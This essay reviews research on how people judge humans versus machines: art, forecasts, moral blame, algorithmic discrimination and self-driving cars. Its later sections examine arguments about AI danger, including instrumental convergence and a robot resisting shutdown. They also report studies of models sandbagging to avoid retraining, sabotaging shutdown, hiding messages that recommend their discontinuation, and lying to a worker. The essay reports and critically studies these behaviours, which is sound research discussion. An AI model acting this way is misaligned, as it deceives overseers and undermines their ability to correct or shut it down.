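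In *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion*, Zhang and Gosline (2023) compared how advertising and campaign messages were rated by people who knew the source and by people who didn't. Knowing that a human had written a message raised its rating, while knowing that an AI had written it made little difference.

A group without labels is a better baseline than none, but its members may have their own ideas about who wrote the text. Suppose readers would give a poem *H* points if they thought it was human work and *A* points if they thought it was AI work, and that unlabelled readers believe with probability *p* that a human wrote it. Their average rating is then *pH* + (1 − *p*)*A*, so:

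apparent bonus from the human label = (1 − *p*)(*H* − *A*)

apparent penalty from the AI label = *p*(*H* − *A*)

Readers in Porter and Machery's study who saw no labels attributed about 58% of the poems to humans. For a total gap of 0.81 points between the two labels, the formulas predict a bonus of 0.34 for the human label and a penalty of 0.47 for the machine label. This split reflects only what readers had assumed about authorship, so it doesn't show whether they favor humans or dislike machines.

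Most people reading an advertisement in 2023 would probably have assumed that a human wrote it. If Zhang and Gosline's uninformed readers did so, then on this account the human label should have added nothing. It did add something, so their result is evidence of a real bonus for the human label. But the human authors were experts, and some of the bonus may have been for expertise.

Researchers could test more cleanly whether people dislike machines or favor humans by attributing some abstract paintings to a trained elephant. A dislike of machines wouldn't affect the ratings of those paintings. If people favor only human work, they would rate the elephant's paintings no higher than the machine's.

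Researchers can test whether people are inferring something from the label by giving them that information directly. If people prefer human art because they assume it took longer, the gap should shrink when they learn that both works took three weeks. Bellaiche and colleagues mention a study by Chamberlain and colleagues in which people became less biased against computer art after watching robots physically produce it. That fits the idea that people had been judging by assumed effort, though the robots may also have seemed more like people. For forecasts, researchers can show people each forecaster's record. If people still prefer the human when the records are equal, the reason can't be that they assume the human has been more reliable.

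Sometimes people respond differently to a human or machine label because they draw an obvious inference from it. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users the same small award from either an account that looked human or one that announced itself as a bot. Users were more likely to send a private reply to the human account, often to say thank you. They could think that thanking a bot is pointless without disliking bots.

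### When a lower rating is a mistake

A lower rating is a mistake only if the label is irrelevant to what the person is rating. In art the label is often relevant, because people judging how profound a picture is may care what its maker was trying to express, and people judging its value may want to own something that a person spent weeks on. Bellaiche and colleagues cite an experiment by Newman and Bloom in which people preferred original artworks to identical forgeries. A collector can know that the two look the same and still pay more for the original. The large gap in the worth of AI-labelled pictures is therefore not evidence of an error.

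This defence is weaker for other ratings. The AI label lowered all 14 ratings in Porter and Machery's experiment, including the one for rhythm. A reader can reasonably find a poem less moving after learning that nobody lived through what it describes, but its rhythm depends on the words, which the label did not change. Readers who rated the rhythm lower had probably let their general disappointment affect how they judged it.

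The accuracy of a forecast doesn't depend on who or what made it. Suppose one group reads that a meteorologist gave a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, another reads that a computer did, and it rains. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 in both cases, so anyone who calls the computer's forecast less accurate is wrong.

Before the outcome is known, the source of a forecast can matter, because a forecaster's record is evidence of how far to trust the next forecast. By the Bayesian test from the opening section, someone who knows that the computer has usually done worse should trust it less. But if the computer's average error over the last hundred days was 0.15 and the meteorologist's was 0.20, a person who still trusts the meteorologist more needs another reason. She might know, for instance, that the computer has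 never had to predict the kind of storm that is coming. Without such a reason, her preference is a bias and will make her judgments less accurate.

Ignoring good advice from an algorithm doesn't always show a bias against machines. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals gave an algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and made less accurate estimates as a result. But the professionals also gave little weight to advice from people, so they may simply have been too sure of themselves.

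## The same act judged morally in humans and machines

People can judge an action differently when told that a machine rather than a person did it, just as they can with a poem or a forecast. Psychologists usually study this with stories in which the agent is described as either a person or a machine. Nearly all the stories are invented, and participants face no consequences for saying that a robot deserves blame. Their answers are therefore better evidence of what people think about wrongdoing by machines than of what they would do about it.

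### A robot at the railway switch

In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues tested a version of the trolley problem on 316 people in two online experiments. In the later version, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and is about to crash. A repairman, or an advanced repair robot, can switch the train to a side track, where it will kill one miner instead. Participants said whether switching the train was permissible, then learned what the agent did and rated how much blame it deserved.

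Malle and colleagues reported that people expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice one person for the others, and blamed the robot more if it didn't. The evidence for the difference in blame is much better, but later summaries often stress the difference in expectations. For example, *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes people as expecting robots to act on utilitarian grounds.

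In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) reanalysed one of the 2015 experiments and found that 73.5% of participants thought it permissible for the robot to switch the train, compared with 65.4% for the human. A gap of that size could easily be chance in a sample of 127. When Scheutz and Malle repeated the study with other Americans, they found no difference in what people thought the robot and the human were allowed to do. The difference in blame did recur across more than 3,000 Americans, but it was small.

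Komatsu and colleagues then ran a harsher version in the United States and Japan. This time the agent could stop the train only by dropping a load of coal onto the track, which would also kill a miner.

| | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who thought it permissible to act | 56.8% | 54.8% |
| Japanese who thought it permissible to act | 39.7% | 50.6% |
| Average blame for acting, both countries | 41.2 | 42.4 |
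| Average blame for not acting, both countries | 14.3 | 23.7 |

People in different countries therefore seem to differ in what they permit a robot to do, but in both countries they blamed a robot more than a human for failing to act. This difference was not statistically significant in the American sample alone. But among participants who had said it was permissible to act, the robot that did nothing got nearly 17 points more blame than the human who did nothing, and this gap was about the same size in both countries.

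Komatsu and colleagues excluded the 21% of people in the robot groups who rejected the robot as a target of moral judgment, for example because it only follows its program. Nobody could reject the human on those grounds, so the groups were no longer fully random. The exclusion probably doesn't explain the result. If everyone excluded had given the robot no blame, its average blame for not acting would fall from 23.7 to about 18.6, which is still higher than the human's 14.3.

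A stronger version of the finding has less support. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz reported that people blame humans more for acting than for not acting, but blame robots more for not acting. In the joint American and Japanese experiment, people blamed both humans and robots more for acting.

Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to imagine and excuse a human's reasons for not acting. A repairman might freeze at the thought of killing someone. If a robot has no such feelings, it lacks that excuse, so it is reasonable to blame the repairman less. But participants read only that he decided not to act, so they would have had to imagine his horror themselves. If they still blamed him less after reading that he had been perfectly calm, this defence of their judgment would fail.

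People also don't want robots simply to save as many lives as possible. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, which reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants, people judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident.

### Whether a machine should decide at all

Some people object to a machine making a moral decision no matter what it decides. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray asked participants to rate on a five-point scale how acceptable it was for a person or a computer to make life-changing decisions.

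| Decision | Person | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

Bigman and Gray traced this aversion to the kind of mind people perceive in machines. They distinguished agency, the capacity to think, plan and act on intentions, from experience, the capacity to feel. Participants rated the parole computer at 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, and the human parole committee at 3.88 and 3.70. In the surgery and drone studies, the difference in acceptability was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for perceived agency and experience.

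That is suggestive, but the same participants gave both sets of ratings, so someone who disliked the idea of a computer deciding may have rated it lower on everything. A better test is to change how much feeling people perceive in the machine and see whether they accept it more readily. Bigman and Gray did this in a later study, and it did not reduce the aversion. Telling people that the machine was more expert did reduce it, if the advantage was obvious enough, and so did limiting the machine to advising a human.

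The effect of expertise suggests that people were partly worried about competence, which is a good reason for caution. Bigman and Gray argued against this explanation because people still preferred a human when the decision turned out well. But one good outcome doesn't show that a decision-maker is reliable, just as getting home safely doesn't show that driving drunk was a good decision.

The comparison was also uneven in places. The parole committee included legal and mental health experts, while the computer was a general government supercomputer. Participants also read that parole depends partly on remorse and on emotional testimony from victims, which one could reasonably doubt a computer would weigh well. The need for compassion is less clear when a surgeon compares a 5% risk of death with probable paralysis, unless compassion helps in deciding how bad each would be for the child.

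### Intention and outcome

In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues looked for a more general pattern by presenting dozens of scenarios to 5,904 people in the United States. They concluded that people judge machines mainly by the harm they do, and humans by both harm and intention.

In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can save half of them for certain, or try to evacuate everyone with a 50% chance of success. If the attempt fails, many people die. Both plans save the same number of people on average. Separate groups judged each choice and outcome.

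| What happened | How people rated the politician, compared with the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Tried to save everyone and failed | More likeable and more morally right, with a less harmful action; equally intentional |
| Tried to save everyone and succeeded | More likeable and more morally right; more intentional |
| Saved half for certain | About the same for likeability, morality and harm; more intentional |

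After the failed evacuation, people gave the politician credit for trying. Hidalgo and colleagues think people expect a moral agent to try to save everyone, so a politician who tries and fails has still done the right thing, while an algorithm that does the same looks defective.

The ratings fit this explanation only loosely. People thought the two failed attempts were equally intentional, and they rated the algorithm's action as more harmful even though the result was the same. In the third version, they saw the politician as more intentional but gave no moral credit for it. The question about intention covered only whether the agent meant to do what it did, while the explanation depends on whether its motive was good.

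The general pattern relies on a statistical model fitted to all the scenarios. A simplified version is:

wrongness of a machine's act = *a* × harm

wrongness of a person's act = *b* × harm × intention

Suppose, with made-up figures, that *a* is 0.5, *b* is 1 and an act has a harm of 8. A machine's act then scores 4, whether or not it was an accident. A person's act scores 0.8 if intention is 0.1, as in an accident, and 7.2 if intention is 0.9. One pair of formulas can therefore explain why people judge machines more harshly for accidents and humans more harshly for deliberate wrongs. But the model predicts people's ratings of wrongness from their own ratings of harm and intention, as Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* explains. People who already disapprove of machines may rate their actions as both more harmful and more wrong, so the model can't show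 that the perceived harm caused the disapproval.

Intentions matter when we judge people because a person who meant to do harm will probably try again. A simple machine like a lawnmower has no intentions, so it makes sense to judge it by results. But results alone are a poor guide even for machines. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits nobody, its engineers have the same fault to fix as if it had killed someone. The more a system can plan, the more we can learn from what it was trying to do, including when it fails.

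People's harsher judgment of machines is harder to defend in scenarios involving physical harm. People rated machines' actions in these scenarios as more harmful and less moral than the same actions by humans, and Hidalgo and colleagues found that differences in perceived intention did not explain most of the difference. Hidalgo suggested in Scientific American that people compare AI with perfection instead of with a person who did the same thing and got the same result. If he is right, the harsher judgment is a bias.

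### Discrimination by an algorithm

People sometimes judge humans more harshly than machines for the same act. Hidalgo, writing for the World Economic Forum (2021), reported that people judged a songwriter who plagiarised lesser-known artists more harshly than a robot that did the same. They also rated human bias in hiring and university admissions as slightly more harmful and less moral than machine bias. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) cites a similar finding by Bigman and colleagues that discrimination by an algorithm causes less moral outrage than discrimination by a person.

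In Hidalgo and colleagues' data, differences in perceived intention explain most of the gap between judgments of humans and machines in cases of unfairness, but not in cases of physical harm. This partly justifies judging the human more harshly for unfairness. A manager who rejects women out of contempt differs from a program trained on skewed examples, and part of the outrage is about that contempt.

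But the applicants lose the same job either way, so contempt can't justify rating the human's decision as more harmful to them. An algorithm may also affect many more people. If each wrongly rejects 5% of applicants, a manager who reads 200 applications a year wrongly rejects 10 people, while a program that screens 200,000 wrongly rejects 10,000. If people are less outraged by each of the program's decisions, the larger injustice could continue for longer.

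### When a person and an AI share the blame

In real cases, a person and an AI often both contribute to the harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (March 2026) gave participants a story in which a user asks an AI for money and the AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts to get it. In one version, the user tells the AI to break into the accounts. In another, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack them. The researchers then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each had caused the losses and how much each was to blame.

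| Instruction | Who gave it | Who hacked | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the bank | Human | AI | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Hack the bank | AI | Human | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| Make money | Human | AI | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Make money | AI | Human | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

People blamed humans more than AIs in the same role. A human who chose to hack got 94 points of blame, and an AI that made the same choice got 74. When the hacker was following orders, the human got 87 and the AI 47. A human who gave the order to hack got 87, and an AI that gave it got 57. The AI got more blame than the human in the third row, but there the AI was the one that chose to commit the crime.

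These comparisons are not strictly random, because Carro and Lagnado recruited the readers of the swapped stories after the other participants. Those readers were about seven years older on average, but the age difference is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap in blame.

Carro and Lagnado think that people see an AI as less autonomous than a human. That can justify blaming an AI hacker less than a human one when both followed orders, since a person can refuse to rob a bank and participants may have assumed that an AI built to follow instructions could not. The justification is weaker when the AI hacked without being told to, because in that story it explicitly made the decision on its own. It may still be reasonable to blame the AI less if it doesn't understand that theft is wrong, but nothing in the story shows whether it does.

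In the row where the user asks only for money, people also gave a fairly innocent human user 50 points of blame, about twice as much as they gave an AI that made the same request of a person. This could be reasonable, because someone who gives a vague order to a powerful tool has some responsibility to watch what it does, whereas an adult asked to make money can be expected to know that this doesn't mean robbery.

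Other studies disagree on who gets more blame. Carro and Lagnado cite work by Stuart and Kneer in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision in an agricultural setting. They also cite a study of mental healthcare by Qiao and colleagues in which people judged humans and AI about equally. Blame seems to depend more on what each agent did and how much control it had than on any general tendency to excuse or condemn machines.

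Blame can also serve to make people more careful, but this may not work on machines. A fine can deter a person or a company, but a chatbot has no money to lose. This is a reason to look for someone else to hold responsible, and people do. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants thought the developer had caused the losses about as much as the AI had. The user's ratings fell, while the AI's hardly changed. This is evidence against the worry that people will blame an autonomous AI and no humans.

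Ratings of responsibility may not predict punishment, though. In an experiment by Leib and colleagues, real people made selfish or generous choices after reading advice from an AI or a human, and evaluators could spend their own money to punish them. The evaluators thought selfish people were more responsible for their choice if the advice had come from an AI, presumably because an AI adviser could take less of the responsibility. But they punished these people no more than those who had followed human advice.

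### Self-driving cars

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one of them had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine, but if both had, people blamed the machine less.

A driver who looks away when she is supposed to be supervising the car deserves blame, but her failure isn't a good reason to blame the car less. If its software doesn't recognise pedestrians in the dark, the manufacturer has to correct that whether or not she was looking at her phone. Awad and colleagues warned that juries could make this mistake and be too lenient about faulty cars. But Carro and Lagnado cite two other studies of automated vehicles in which people blamed the system more than the human, so this leniency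 may be limited to crashes in which both the driver and the car make a mistake.

People seem much less lenient when they decide whether to ride in a self-driving car. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked how safe these cars would have to be before people would use them. A car slightly safer than the average driver was not enough, and many people wanted a level of safety that the researchers thought might be unrealistic. One explanation they gave was algorithm aversion. The other was that most drivers think they are better than average, so a car that beats the average driver still seems worse than they are.

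The second explanation would be a good reason if the belief were true. Say the average driver has four crashes per million miles and the car has three. A driver who believes she has only two is right to keep driving herself if she does, but if she is average, she has a third more crashes than she would in the car. Most drivers can't be safer than the median driver, so many of those who refuse the car on these grounds are making a mistake.

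There are better reasons to ask for a margin of safety. One is uncertainty about the car's record. American drivers kill roughly one person per 100 million miles. Even a fleet that had killed nobody would have to drive about 300 million miles before anyone could be 95% confident that its death rate was lower, and the count would start again if a software update changed how the cars drive. A second reason is that every copy of a system can share the same fault. A bad update could make a million cars fail to brake on the same morning, while a million human drivers wouldn't all make the same mistake at once. Two fleets with the same average number of deaths can therefore differ greatly in how many people they might kill in a single day.

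Both reasons are better arguments for careful testing and gradual release than for a permanent demand for near-perfection. Once a car has a long record of causing fewer deaths than human drivers do, and the manufacturer can stop a faulty update from spreading, keeping it off the road leads to more deaths. Anyone who still insists on a much higher standard for the car should be able to name another danger that justifies it.

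### Judging all AIs by the act of one

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis report two experiments, with about 1,400 people, on how much one AI's bad behavior affects people's opinions of other AIs. In the first, participants thought worse of a human or chatbot assistant that had acted immorally, and also of similar assistants. This spillover was about as strong for human assistants as for chatbots.

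In the second experiment, the researchers gave the agent a name and described it only as a human or an AI. After the agent acted badly, participants still thought worse of AIs in general, but no longer thought worse of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike because AIs belong to a different group. The double standard appeared only with this second way of describing the agent, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

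Whether the spillover is a mistake depends on how much the AIs have in common. If one copy of a chatbot gives dangerous advice, another copy of the same version will probably give it too, and calling the first one Sam doesn't change that. A person's name, by contrast, is a reminder that she is an individual and that most other people had nothing to do with what she did. One chatbot's fault is weaker evidence about a different company's chatbot, although some faults may recur because developers use similar training methods and text, and it is weaker still about a program that reads X-rays.

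In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian. It was reasonable to trust Uber's other test cars less after that, because those cars ran much the same software. Trusting every company's cars less by the same amount would have required evidence that the other companies' cars had the same fault.

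## Arguments about AI danger drawn from human and animal nature

People use humans and other animals to predict what a very capable AI would do, but how well this works depends on what the AI has in common with them. People who disagree about AI danger accuse each other of thinking too much in human terms. Some think people fear AI because they imagine it as a power-hungry human, and others think people are confident in AI because they imagine it as a decent one.

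### A drive to dominate

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the case against fear in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. The drive to dominate others comes from natural selection, not from intelligence.
2. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
3. So an intelligent AI will not want to dominate people unless someone gives it that goal.
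4. People who expect it to want this are projecting their own nature onto it.

Zador and LeCun's evidence for the first premise comes from animals. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and have offspring, so people associate it with dominance. But female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans mostly live alone. In both species, the males fight over access to females, so they suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Steven Pinker, quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), similarly complains that AI takeover stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

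This argument is a good answer to the claim that every sufficiently clever machine will want to rule, but an AI could be dangerous without wanting to rule. An elephant can destroy a farmer's maize crop by eating it, with no wish to dominate him.

An LLM can also acquire a drive without evolving, because it learns from text written by people, who did evolve. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises many claims about dangerous AI behaviour, but accepts that models could copy human schemes for deceiving others and gaining power, because the training data describe so many of them.

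### Intelligence without human values

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, warned that people think they understand AI much better than they do. One of his examples was the old science fiction magazine cover on which an alien monster carries off a beautiful woman. The artist had assumed that a creature with a completely different history would share a man's taste in women. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this kind of reasoning into two theses, which are the first two premises of the case against complacency:

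1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
2. For a wide range of final goals, it helps to stay in operation, keep the same goals and acquire resources (the instrumental convergence thesis).
3. So a very capable AI might resist being switched off, or take resources people need, without any evolved drive.
4. People who trust it to see that this would be senseless or cruel are expecting it to share human sense and values.

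Expecting a machine to have human values, without evidence that it does, is anthropomorphic. It is also an anthropocentric error if it leads people to overlook a danger that doesn't look human. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, describes such a danger, an AI that is indifferent to people and kills them as a side effect of pursuing something else, without hating them or misunderstanding its instructions.

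The two arguments have more in common than the accusations suggest. Pinker's claim that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" is close to Bostrom's first thesis, and Zador and LeCun's example of elephants supports that thesis. If intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, it presumably doesn't bring kindness either.

The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and some may be far more likely than others. Companies try to train their models to be helpful and harmless, so the AIs they produce are unlikely to have random goals. The real disagreements are about which goals training produces and how many of those goals would make gaining power useful.

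### Reasons to stay switched on

*Instrumental Convergence?* explains Bostrom's second thesis with an imaginary agent called Sia. Whatever Sia wants, she is more likely to get it if she survives and keeps wanting it.

In a public discussion of Zador and LeCun's article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and it can prevent this with no downside. That would raise its chance of success from 99% to 100%, so the robot would prevent it even without a survival instinct. LeCun replied that developers would have to be very stupid not to put safeguards into a powerful machine's goals.

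Developers might deter the robot with a penalty for interfering with its off switch. If the penalty equals 5% of the value of delivering the coffee, the robot leaves the switch alone when the chance of being switched off is 1%, but not when it is 10%. A larger penalty would cover more cases, but it would still have to apply to every way of avoiding shutdown, including ones the developers hadn't thought of. Russell's example therefore shows that a robot can resist being switched off without a survival instinct, but it doesn't show that safeguards must fail.

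In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, often agreed with Russell but thought that both sides had missed the main question. That question was how likely it is, given the goals a system may have, that seeking power is its best strategy or that it learns to seek power through training.

Several theorems address the first half of that question. As a simple example, suppose a machine that stays on can bring about any of nine outcomes, while switching it off leads to a tenth. If its goals rank the ten outcomes at random, there is a 90% chance that the top-ranked one requires the machine to stay on.

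Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, doubts that these theorems tell us much about the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Preferring to stay on falls far short of taking over the world. If a machine's goals are random and nine of its ten possible outcomes require it to stay on, it has a 90% chance of preferring to stay on. But a developer who trains it to accept being switched off is trying to make it prefer the tenth outcome.

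Turner's later essay *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* raises the further difficulty that predicting which plan an AI will choose requires some knowledge of how it chooses. The world determines only which plans would work. For example, if Turner is standing in a hallway between a room with an apple and a room with a banana, the building may prevent him from eating both within a minute, but it doesn't determine which room he enters.

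*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim that a rational agent will protect its goals. Dropping a goal isn't irrational in itself, because the agent no longer has the goal it is failing to pursue. A medical student who loses interest in medicine, for example, can sensibly leave. This argument challenges the idea that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals, but it is less effective when the agent plans ahead. A student who still wants to be a doctor today has a reason to refuse a pill that would make her lose interest tomorrow.

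### What counts as a goal

These arguments assume that AI systems pursue goals. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks the word "goals" has misled people. An animal's goals are lasting drives that it carries from one situation to another, along with a deep impulse to preserve itself, whereas a program's goals are narrow targets that depend on the context. An LLM does nothing until someone prompts it. Boudry also cites Eric Drexler's observation that developers increasingly build systems from many specialised models, which start up for a brief task and then stop. Such a system may contain no single, lasting agent that could want anything.

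Boudry is right that a chatbot's talk of its wishes is poor evidence of a lasting drive. But the coffee robot could have a reason to avoid interruption without such a drive, as long as it chooses means to an end while it works on its task. A goal that lasts an hour gives it that reason for an hour, and one of Boudry's readers points out that this matters more as agents work on longer tasks. Narrow goals still limit the danger, because a robot that has delivered its coffee has no further reason to protect itself.

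Boudry also argues that an LLM can't really deceive, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception succeeds. That may be a good definition for biology, but a customer who loses her savings because of a chatbot's false statement is just as badly off whether or not the statement counts as deception. Boudry accepts that even the appearance of deception can be worrying.

### Humans and gorillas

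Gorillas are much stronger than humans, yet their survival depends on what humans decide. Many writers on AI danger use this to warn about what could happen to humans if machines became more intelligent than them. *The selfish machine* replies that humans and gorillas both came from natural selection while AI did not, which is one of several differences between the cases.

| Causal feature | Humans and gorillas | AI and people |
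|---|---|---|
| One side is much better at planning and inventing | Yes | Shared in some fields, and possibly in most later |
| That side can pool what its members learn | Yes, through language and writing | Shared, through copies and common records |
| Both sides need the same resources | Yes, above all land | Partly shared: data centres need land and power, but not food |
| Evolution gave the stronger side drives to compete | Yes | Missing, except for what models learn from human text |
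| The weaker side designed the stronger one | No | A difference in people's favour |
| The weaker side can test, retrain or switch off the stronger one | No | A difference in people's favour, while the controls work |

AI's lack of an evolved drive to dominate matters less than *The selfish machine* suggests. People rarely harm gorillas to dominate them. They clear forest for farms and mines, hunt for meat and spread diseases. The comparison with gorillas does require a conflict between what the stronger side wants and what the weaker side needs. Evolution created that conflict by making people hungry, and something else would have to create it for AI.

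The comparison is therefore good evidence that if AI systems far more capable than people pursue goals that conflict with human needs, people's present advantages may not protect them for long. It provides almost no evidence about how likely that conflict is.

The comparison with gorillas may also encourage people to watch for the wrong thing. A person alone in the forest without tools has no power over a gorilla. Humans gained power over gorillas by cooperating in large numbers and passing on what they learned. A machine cleverer than any person may therefore be less important than thousands of moderately clever machines that can work together.

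Developers have influence over what AI systems will pursue, whereas gorillas never had any over what humans would want. How reassured people should be depends mostly on this difference and on how much influence training gives developers.

### Natural selection and training

Zador and LeCun use evolution to argue that AI will lack a survival instinct, while people who worry about AI use it to argue that training can go wrong. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who care about other things too, such as sugar and sex, and who use contraception. Likewise, a developer who selects for one thing may get a system that pursues something else.

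| Causal feature | Natural selection | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps changes that do better by some measure | Yes | Shared |
| Produces mechanisms that nobody designed in detail | Yes | Shared |
| Can produce goals that differ from the measure | Yes | Shared in principle; how often is disputed |
| Tries out random changes | Yes | Mostly missing: the usual method calculates which way to adjust each parameter |
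| Rewards staying alive and reproducing | Yes | Missing, unless the task itself rewards it |
| Has someone who chooses the measure and can change it | No | A difference in people's favour |

The fifth row supports Zador and LeCun. An animal that doesn't avoid death leaves few descendants, but a network that answers questions doesn't score better for wanting to exist. The third row supports their opponents, because it doesn't depend on survival. Summerfield and colleagues mention a large literature on AI systems that found unintended ways to earn their rewards.

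Selection also continues after training, since companies keep some models and drop others. Dan Hendrycks argues that competition between companies already exposes AI to natural selection. Human Progress's *Why HAL 9000 was afraid to die and real AIs aren't* answers that this looks more like the domestication of animals, because people decide which systems "reproduce" and choose friendly, obedient ones.

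Domestication is probably the better comparison for AI that remains under human control, but it offers limited reassurance because a breeder can select only for behaviour she sees. If she keeps the dogs that leave her dinner alone while she is in the room, she may get dogs that steal it when she goes out. Boudry concedes that developers may likewise have to judge AI by its behaviour without understanding what produces it. He also accepts that AI systems that copied themselves in the wild could eventually evolve their own drives, and he supports a ban on releasing such systems.

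### Chimpanzees and scheming models

Human nature and evolution can only suggest what to look for in AI systems. Since about 2023, researchers have also been testing models for "scheming", or covertly and strategically pursuing goals that their developers or users don't want. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to use language.

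The chimpanzee Washoe, who learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. People took this as evidence that she could combine signs into new phrases, but researchers had mostly noted down impressive cases, without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, until he recorded and counted Nim's signs. One of Nim's longest sequences was 16 signs begging for an orange. Terrace also found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, much as Clever Hans's questioners had prompted the horse.

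Summerfield and colleagues see four of the same weaknesses in research on scheming.

| Weakness | In ape research | In AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes | "Water bird" | GPT-4 lied to a worker to get help with a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested the hiring site and done the browsing |
| Missing controls | No estimate of chance combinations | Models that researchers told to underperform did so, which may show only that they follow instructions |
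| Unclear theory | No agreement on what would count as language | No agreed way to distinguish scheming from following one of two conflicting instructions |
| Exaggerated interpretation | Begging treated as grammar | A report used the word "pretending" or its relatives 137 times, although a model may have no single identity behind its roles |

One suggested control for studies in which a model resists being switched off is to tell the model to recommend one dessert, then tell it that another is better. If it wavers between desserts as often as it wavers between finishing its work and shutting down, the shutdown result may not show anything specific to self-preservation. But an AI that ignores a shutdown order out of confusion is still ignoring it, so the control would do more to identify the cause, and therefore the remedy, than to show that the behaviour is safe.

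The ape comparison has limits too. Unlike the abilities of AI systems, Washoe's were not doubling every few months. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this difference breaks the analogy and sometimes justifies publishing early. They also chose a field that ended in disappointment, but De Waal's examples of anthropodenial are cases from the same science in which sceptics missed real abilities. The history shows how researchers can fool themselves about animals, but it doesn't establish whether AI researchers have fooled themselves too.

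### Answers to the comparison

Some of the evidence already went beyond models following instructions. The evaluation company Apollo Research told models in its tests to pursue a goal above all else, so the tests revealed more about what models could do than about what they were inclined to do. But before *Lessons from a Chimp* appeared, Carlsmith pointed out an exception in the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on multiplication problems when documentation said that a high score would lead to training that removed its ability to solve them, and it seems to have acted on its default motivations there. Carlsmith also thought the study behind the "pretending" report gave more direct evidence of a model's own inclinations, and Summerfield and colleagues praise that study for its controls.

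In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues largely accept the criticism. They distinguish between evidence of what a model does, what effects this has and why the model does it. Evidence of what a model does is enough for a company to start monitoring the behaviour, but a claim about the model's intentions requires evidence of why it behaves that way. They think it would be a mistake to wait for certainty before acting or to describe uncertain evidence as settled.

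Gupta and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which models sabotaged a shutdown procedure. A later investigation attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions and to the models' incentive to finish their task. Gupta and colleagues treat both explanations as alternatives to self-preservation. The ambiguity is a real alternative, because clearer instructions would fix it. But Russell's coffee robot also avoids shutdown to finish its task, so the second explanation supports the argument from instrumental reasons.

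The most direct answer came from the UK AI Security Institute itself. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) put 23 models in 11 invented workplace situations where a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. They varied 12 features of the situations independently and collected 628,653 responses. Six features were strategic, such as a threat to replace the AI, which should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and instructions to behave well.

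Each feature's effect was measured by how much it multiplied the odds of misbehaviour. Doubling the odds raises a 1% rate to about 2%, or a 33% rate to 50%. The strategic features accounted for slightly more than half of what the 12 features together could explain, and their share did not clearly grow or shrink in more capable models. Giving the AI a goal, or making its goal conflict with people's, increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect.

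But it made little difference whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything, which is a problem for the argument from instrumental reasons. A model that misbehaves as a means to a goal would probably do so less when misbehaving wouldn't help. Järviniemi and colleagues take the result as some evidence that the models responded more to salient parts of the story than to consequences. They also warn that the stories often gave only subtle signs of whether misbehaviour would achieve anything, so the models may not have noticed them.

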